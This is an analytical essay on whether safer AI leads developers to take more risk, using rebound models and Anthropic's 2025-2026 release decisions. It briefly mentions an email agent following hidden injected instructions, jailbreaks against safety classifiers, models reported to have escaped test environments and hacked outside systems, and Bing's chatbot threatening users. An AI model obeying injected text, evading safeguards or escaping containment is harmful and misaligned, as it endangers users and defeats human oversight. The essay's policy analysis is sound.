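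Such a rule needs a boundary between capability research and other work. Westover and Sheffield propose one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), but admit that no boundary can identify exactly which work will improve capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. That is sensible if the aim is to slow development, but a funder who used the same boundary to choose safety projects would reject some good ones.

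A funder could instead go by researchers' aims. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The definition covers harms from bias to catastrophe and is a reasonable way to decide who belongs to a field. But by the same reasoning, a fuel-injection project that aims to save petrol would count as climate research even if it led people to burn more.

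The most reliable comparisons hold the model and its use fixed. Suppose a company adds a filter to an agent that reads email, and the share of hidden malicious instructions that the agent follows falls from 2% to 1%. This halves the risk per attack, much as a better engine reduces emissions per kilometre. But if the company then lets the agent read more people's email, and it receives more than twice as many attacks as before, the number of successful attacks will rise. Because this harm is common, the company can check for such a rise by counting successful attacks.

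## Whether safer AI leads developers to take more risk

Just as efficiency reduces the fuel needed to drive a kilometre, safety work reduces the risk from a given AI capability. Developers may respond by releasing more capable systems, selling them to more people or supervising them less. Total risk falls only if this response adds less risk than the safety work removes.

Most research on risk compensation is about road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such response, though it may be slow and hard to detect, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer. The strongest evidence for a large response comes from NASCAR, an American form of car racing. Racing drivers have more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, because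 going slightly faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether developers' incentives are closer to those of racing drivers or commuters.

### One developer without rivals

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a small model of the problem. Safety researchers do an amount of safety work, S. A developer then chooses a level of deployment, C, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely people use it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

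survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If C is half of S, for example, survival is 61%. Doubling both C and S leaves it unchanged.

A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI. The developer therefore maximises

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in deployment raises the payoff from survival in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival in proportion to 1/S. The developer stops when the two are equal, which gives

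C = S − k

If S is below k, the developer sets C to zero, the highest level of deployment that carries no risk. If S is above k, the probability of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive. The table shows the results for k = 1. In the last column, the developer can't raise C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Chosen deployment (C), no limit | Survival, no limit | Survival with C limited to 3 |
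|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples deployment from 1 to 3, so the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. If the developer had kept deployment at 1, it would have risen to 78%. With the chance of catastrophe in place of energy use, the rebound formula gives a rebound of about 178%.

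The limit in the last column is more realistic, because customers and computing power eventually run out. With this limit, the relationship between safety work and survival is U-shaped. Safety work lowers survival until the developer reaches the limit, at S = 4, and raises it from then on. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular, while later ones mostly made each flight safer.

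The size of the effect depends on the formula for survival. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, and k is still 1, safety work backfires much less. Raising S from 1 to 5 lowers survival from 89% to 80%, and raising it to 16 lowers survival to 75%.

The developer always gains from safety work in this model. Its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9 when S goes from 2 to 4. But compensation that benefits the developer can harm other people, as the driver's extra kilometres can. If other people share the benefits of deployment but value life without AI at 10 instead of 1, the same increase in S lowers their expected payoff from about 6.7 to 6.1. It would have been 10 if S had stayed at 1.

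### How much restraint there is to relax

Trammell expects safety work to backfire when two conditions hold. The first, which most people would agree is true, is that life without further deployment is better than the catastrophe. The second is that developers are keeping deployment far below the level they would choose if safety were no concern.

Critics doubt the second condition. If developers already build and release systems about as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go much faster. They are like the developer in the table who has reached the limit of 3, and further safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed that this was true of the systems of 2024. He thought the condition could hold later, when a system might offer enormous benefits but also pose a serious risk, which would give its developer a strong reason to hold back.

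Developers now talk much more about restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that by September Amodei was publicly calling for slower development. Such statements are weak evidence of how companies behave, and their release decisions are better evidence. But if developers do agree to slow down, the objection loses much of its force, because safety work could then weaken their restraint.

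Relaxing a slowdown could be reasonable, since its purpose is to let safety catch up, but developers may overestimate how far safety has caught up. Suppose the safety level S is really 2, but a misleading benchmark convinces the developer that it is 4. The developer then chooses a deployment level of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. Safetywashing could therefore increase risk.

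Research that reveals dangers has the opposite effect, because it lowers the developer's estimate of S without changing S itself. Defenders of safety work point out that much of it reveals dangers. Such research can also bring developers' estimates closer together, which matters because the most optimistic developer is the most likely to go ahead.

Compensation also depends on which risks the work removes. Suppose any release carries an additional 10% risk, whatever level of deployment the developer chooses. At S = 2, removing that risk raises survival from 55% to 61%, and the developer still chooses a deployment of 1. Similarly, cheaper car insurance doesn't lower the fuel cost of the next kilometre. But it might persuade someone to buy a car, just as removing a fixed risk might persuade a hesitant developer to release a system.

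### Competing developers

Competition can lead developers to offset safety improvements by taking more risk, even if they gain nothing from deployment except an advantage over their rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems (make them act according to human values) and every company learns how to do it. Years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

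In their model, each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. The discovery makes a system of any given performance safer. But a company can use some of this gain to raise performance, and if it doesn't, it may lose to a rival that does.

In a simple contest between two developers, the whole gain from better safety work can disappear. Suppose each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined deployment, and each values survival at 1 and winning at an additional 1. If survival depends on combined deployment as in Trammell's formula, each developer chooses a deployment of S/6, and survival is 72% however large S is. Better safety work leads both to deploy more, but each still has a 50% chance of winning. A developer with no rival would already have the prize, so it would take no risk.

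Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, describes a "performance boundary" beyond which further gains in performance are too expensive to be practical. Once companies reach it, safety improvements always reduce risk. If neither developer in the simple contest can raise its deployment above 0.5, they reach that boundary at S = 3, and doubling S to 6 raises survival from 72% to 85%.

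Safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies already take as much risk as they can. If companies are limiting their risk, a small improvement may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help.

In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety improvement leaves total risk higher than before only if it works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. The group calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It also notes that safer systems may encourage researchers to push the performance boundary outwards, a form of risk compensation that the model leaves out.

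In two models from 2026, whether safer AI leads developers to take more risk depends on the kind of safety improvement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology until they stop for good. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, rises as the technology advances. When each firm can see whether the other has stopped, neither advances past the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard.

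Lowering the hazard raises this ceiling. With the growth rates from one of their examples, firms don't advance at all if the hazard starts at 0.8. If they advance all the way to the ceiling, the chance of survival is 37% when the hazard starts at 0.4 and 22% when it starts at 0.2. Trammell's model without a limit has the same pattern.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and restart, and a safety threshold that advances at a steady speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate of 1 as its rival's capability advances. Suppose the threshold advances at half the firms' top speed and the hazard above it is constant. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with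 the threshold. Above 1, keeping pace is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, but racing is not.

Halving the hazard from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore rules out a safe pace, and endless racing is certain to end in disaster. But if the hazard stays at 0.8 and safety advances at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the cut-offs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research can encourage a race by making it less deadly to go too far, or discourage one by helping safety catch up faster, and a real project might do both.

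Safety work can still reduce risk during a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies that each devote 5% of their computing power to safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all three to devote 25% lowers the chance to about 54%. A shared limit on the computing power used for capability research lowers it to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than the exact percentages. The comparison suggests that much more safety work would help even without a limit on capability research, but far less than the limit would.

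There is little direct evidence on how people respond to safer races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it.

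This is mild evidence against strong compensation. If players make half their choices unsafe in both cases, lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% cuts their actual risk from 45% to 30%, and nothing offsets the gain. But the players risked only their own winnings in a short game, while an AI company might risk a catastrophe that also harms everyone else.

### Careful and careless developers

Safety work could also raise risk even if no developer becomes less cautious. Suppose researchers show that AI systems need more safeguards, but no law requires these safeguards. Careful developers adopt them and slow down, so careless developers gain a lead. That lead may grow, because better models attract investment and help to build the next generation.

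Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to lead the field, and only the leader can cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 4% if the careful developer leads and 20% if the careless one does, for an average of 12%. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk to 2% but slows that developer down, so its chance of leading falls to 40%. The average risk rises to 12.8%. If the safeguard didn't slow the careful developer at all, the average would fall to 11%. If the law made both developers use it, and it halved both their risks and slowed them equally, the average would fall to 6%.

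The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports one step of this argument, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The other steps are less certain. Careful developers may win customers who want reliable systems, and a cheap safeguard may appeal to careless developers too. The argument therefore applies mainly to expensive safeguards that only some developers adopt.

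Subsidising more careful developers can reduce or increase the risk of disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer counts as safety-conscious if it believes safety takes a lot of computing power to achieve. In the model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes it more likely. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk arbitrarily small, because that developer can win the race while still putting a lot of computing power into safety.

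### The backfire condition applied to AI

In Trammell's model, as with fuel, a 1% improvement backfires if it raises use by more than 1%. At S = 2 and k = 1, a 1% increase in safety work raises deployment by about 2%, so risk goes up. At S = 4, it raises deployment by about 1.3%. This increase keeps shrinking as S rises, but it stays above 1% unless deployment reaches a limit.

The response is this strong partly because risk is the only thing that discourages deployment in the model. Real developers also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. If risk is a small part of what holds them back, lowering it should change their plans only a little, just as cheaper fuel lowers the full cost of driving by a limited amount. This is the objection that developers show little restraint, put in energy terms.

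Regulation also has similar effects in energy and AI. A law that limits the chance of catastrophe works like a cap on emissions. While the limit is binding, better safety work allows more deployment and leaves the risk unchanged. A limit on deployment is more like a limit on kilometres driven, so safety work under it always reduces risk. If a law kept C at 1 in Trammell's model, raising S from 2 to 4 would raise the probability of survival from 61% to 78%. But a limit on deployment is harder to apply, because regulators can read a car's odometer but have no agreed way to measure deployment.

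The comparison with energy is weakest when the harm is irreversible. If an efficiency gain backfires, a government can tax fuel the following year and limit the damage. Some climate damage, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, is also irreversible, but it generally builds up over many years of emissions. An AI catastrophe could happen before anyone has measured how developers respond to safer systems.

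The timing of developers' response also matters more when harm is irreversible. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year. Safety work lowers it to 1% for three years, but developers then take more risk, which raises it to 3%. For the first five years, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe is higher with the safety work, but after ten years it is 78%, compared with 82% without the work. Safety work that developers will eventually more than offset can therefore still be worth doing if governments use the safer years to agree on a limit.

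## What AI release decisions show so far

AI companies have sometimes released systems more widely because safety work succeeded. In the clearest case, Anthropic released a class of model to everyone in June 2026, after restricting it to selected organisations in April. Training from human feedback is an older case, but a more disputed one because it made chatbots both safer and more useful.

### Training from human feedback

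GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained only to continue text, so if a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a child, it might answer with a list of similar requests. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, an improved version. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to each request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a score to train the first.

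OpenAI's testers preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text. InstructGPT's training reduced some harms per answer while improving the product, much as precise fuel injection can save petrol or add power.

Safety work seems to have widened access even before that. OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind a waiting list until November 2021. It credited the change to progress on safety, including a content filter and early models that followed instructions better. Rivals were selling similar models by then, so competition may have mattered too.

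ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. Critics charged that safety researchers had turned language models into a commercial success and so drawn money into building more dangerous ones. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work, which he had helped to start at OpenAI. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

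His main argument was that OpenAI could have built a similar chatbot without the ranking step, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He thought holding it back might have slowed progress for a while, but people would then have underestimated the models and caught up more abruptly later. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

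Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, replied that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from human feedback. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that he meant 2% to 5% of all AI investment. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra investment did more harm than most AI investment, because more of it went towards general AI.

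Two cases provide some evidence on whether imitation would have been enough. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the improvement modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had released it without reinforcement learning, and called it commercially unviable. But he was guessing about its training, and Microsoft kept the chatbot running by limiting the length of conversations. This suggests that cruder fixes could partly substitute for reinforcement learning, as Christiano had argued.

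If others would have done the work anyway, its benefits are smaller too. If human feedback would have arrived a year later without safety researchers, they can take credit for only a year of safer chatbots and a year of extra experience with the method. Christiano accepted that the work mainly affected timing, but said timing matters a great deal in research. He also thought the experience was valuable, because researchers need to try basic methods before they can study how those methods fail.

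The critics are probably right that human feedback increased the use of AI, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. But most of the increase came from customers who wanted a better product, so it is weak evidence that developers take more risk when their systems become safer.

### Releases that depended on safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections than any earlier Anthropic model had. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that checked requests and answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without the classifiers.

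Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. Its policy required them unless the company could show that a model fell well short of a danger threshold. Because the protections were ready, Anthropic could launch Opus 4 before settling the question. This probably saved time, but Anthropic did not say how much.

The company also narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) than through theft. The approaching launch may have influenced the change, but the changelog is not evidence of that.

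The link between safeguards and access is much clearer in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security teams and software providers, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. They do this in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users get the full capability of the restricted version.

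| 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's most capable models | Anthropic's view of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected organisations | Too weak for general release |
| June | Everyone, with risky requests passed to a weaker model | Strong enough, but too broad |
| August | Everyone, with about 85% fewer biology requests passed on | More precise |
| November | No general release of new frontier models for now | Below the standard that more capable models need |

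Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released the model publicly less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards seem to have improved. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Export controls unrelated to the quality of the classifiers then interrupted access until the US government lifted them.

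The November entry is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

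### How a release rule turns better filters into wider use

Under a rule like this, a better filter leads directly to wider release, because the model is held back until the filter improves. Amodei regards that as an advantage. CyberScoop reports that he would rather block models until safeguards improve than limit computing power, because a block gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Anthropic (2026) offers some support for this view, crediting the company's earlier policy with pushing it to develop its weapons classifiers.

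The wider release may still lower risk, depending on what the company would have done without the better filter. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a new model for a serious attack. The old filter would stop 90% of them, and the new one stops 99%, so a release with the new filter helps 10 people. If the company would otherwise never have released the model, the new filter raises the number helped from zero to 10. But if commercial pressure would have led it to release the model with the old filter, the number falls from 100 to 10. The new filter reduces the expected number if the chance of a release with the old filter was above 10%.

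This leaves out the benefits of release, such as defenders using the model to repair software before attackers find the flaws. It also leaves out growth in the number of attempts. A rule that a filter must stop 99% of attempts works like a per-kilometre emissions standard. If the number of attempts doubles, the number of people who get help doubles to 20, and the company still complies. Anthropic's rule is better than a fixed percentage in one respect, because it requires better filters for more capable models.

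More precise filters also widen use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months", so even a crude safeguard brought the release forward. In August, an update with a new classifier allowed many ordinary medical questions. Anthropic tested whether this classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. If it catches them as reliably as before, the update increases use with almost no extra risk.

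### When safety did not hold development back

A safeguard can speed up a release only if its absence would have caused a delay. Anthropic's original 2023 policy seemed to guarantee such a delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level.

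In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its new policy separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its other reasons are that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold and that governments had been slow to act. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

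The company's stated reasons could reflect sincere worry about careless rivals, a wish to keep selling, or both. Anthropic says it put the stricter protections of 2025 in place at reasonable cost, so it is hard to tell whether it would have kept the old commitment once doing so became expensive.

The new policy still requires a delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Safety work at one company could therefore slow down another, which is the reverse of a rebound. But both commitments apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't.

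Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused releases anyway and postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei considers six weeks a long time when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, the postponement shows that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but the restraint is so small that better safeguards could loosen it very little.

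The motives for the November decisions are less clear than the decisions themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers take staff away from other work, which makes them better evidence of commitment than an essay. But the company had gone public earlier that month, safety researchers were publicly criticising it, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise makes it hard to argue that they saw the delay as a serious loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

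### Whether reliability and trust limit business use

Customers can also limit deployment. If businesses avoid AI because they don't trust it, making it more reliable will increase its use even if developers stay just as cautious.

There is little direct evidence for this. In 2024 Kathryn Bonney and colleagues at the US Census Bureau reported that American firms not using AI most often said it didn't apply to their business. This suggests that reliability was not the main barrier for most firms then. The survey is old, though, and some of those firms might have found uses for a system they could trust with more of their work.

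Companies that sell AI behave as if trust matters to some customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a September release that came with new privacy protections for businesses, and suggests that addressing customers' concerns is becoming part of any launch. One of those concerns probably came from a safeguard Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, when it began storing business customers' requests and answers for 30 days to detect attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company is now preparing a system that would monitor data stored on the customer's own computers, so that more firms whose rules forbid outside storage could use the models.

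A safeguard can reduce business use as well as increase it. The clearest example is drug research, where Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional work in August because its classifiers blocked too much of it. Demand already existed, so a more precise filter or a programme for vetted researchers could increase use quickly.

### What data would measure a rebound

The formula from energy can be applied to any harm common enough to count:

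rebound = 1 − (actual fall in incidents ÷ expected fall in incidents)

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a model, and 5% succeed. A new filter halves the success rate, so the company expects incidents to fall from 50 to 25. It then opens the model to more users, and attempts rise to 1,400. Incidents fall only to 35, so the rebound cancels 40% of the expected reduction. If attempts had risen above 2,000, the filter would have backfired, with more than 50 incidents a month.

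Researchers would need three kinds of data to estimate the rebound for a real model. The first is the release delay, the time between when the model was otherwise ready and when the company released it. Suppose a model causes 10 incidents a week once released, and the company would have delayed release by 10 weeks to build an adequate filter. A better filter halves the incidents and is ready after four weeks. In the year after the model was otherwise ready, there are 240 incidents instead of 420. If the company had still released it after 10 weeks, there would have been 210. The earlier release therefore adds back 30 of the 210 incidents the better filter would have prevented, a rebound of about 14%.

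Companies don't usually publish the date when a model was ready apart from its safeguards, and the absence of a delay can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections for Opus 4 before any of its models needed them. An outsider would see no delay and might wrongly conclude that the safeguards had no effect on the launch.

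The second kind of data is the scope of access, which includes the number of users, the share of requests the model answers in full, and what it may do without a person's approval. Letting an agent make payments by itself widens its deployment, even if it has no new customers. Use inside the company also counts. CyberScoop reports that during the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems. A pause on public release would not have prevented that.

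The third is the number of incidents before and after the safeguard, counted in the same way and with the same effort. Researchers would also have to work out how much of any extra use the safeguard caused, because AI use is growing anyway and prices change. For example, Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and the lower price would have attracted more users whatever its filters were like.

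Anthropic's August update offers a way to separate these causes because it changed the biology filter but not the cybersecurity filter. Suppose biology use then rose by 60% while cybersecurity use rose by 20%. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the new filter increased biology use by about a third. Researchers could check whether the number of dangerous biology requests that got through had risen or fallen. A company could get a more reliable answer by giving a new filter to a random half of its customers first.

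Outsiders can't make these comparisons without the company's records. But Anthropic has recently given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. If that access extends to usage records, the evaluators could measure how many attacks the filters miss and how many people use the models, once before the current pause ends and again afterwards.
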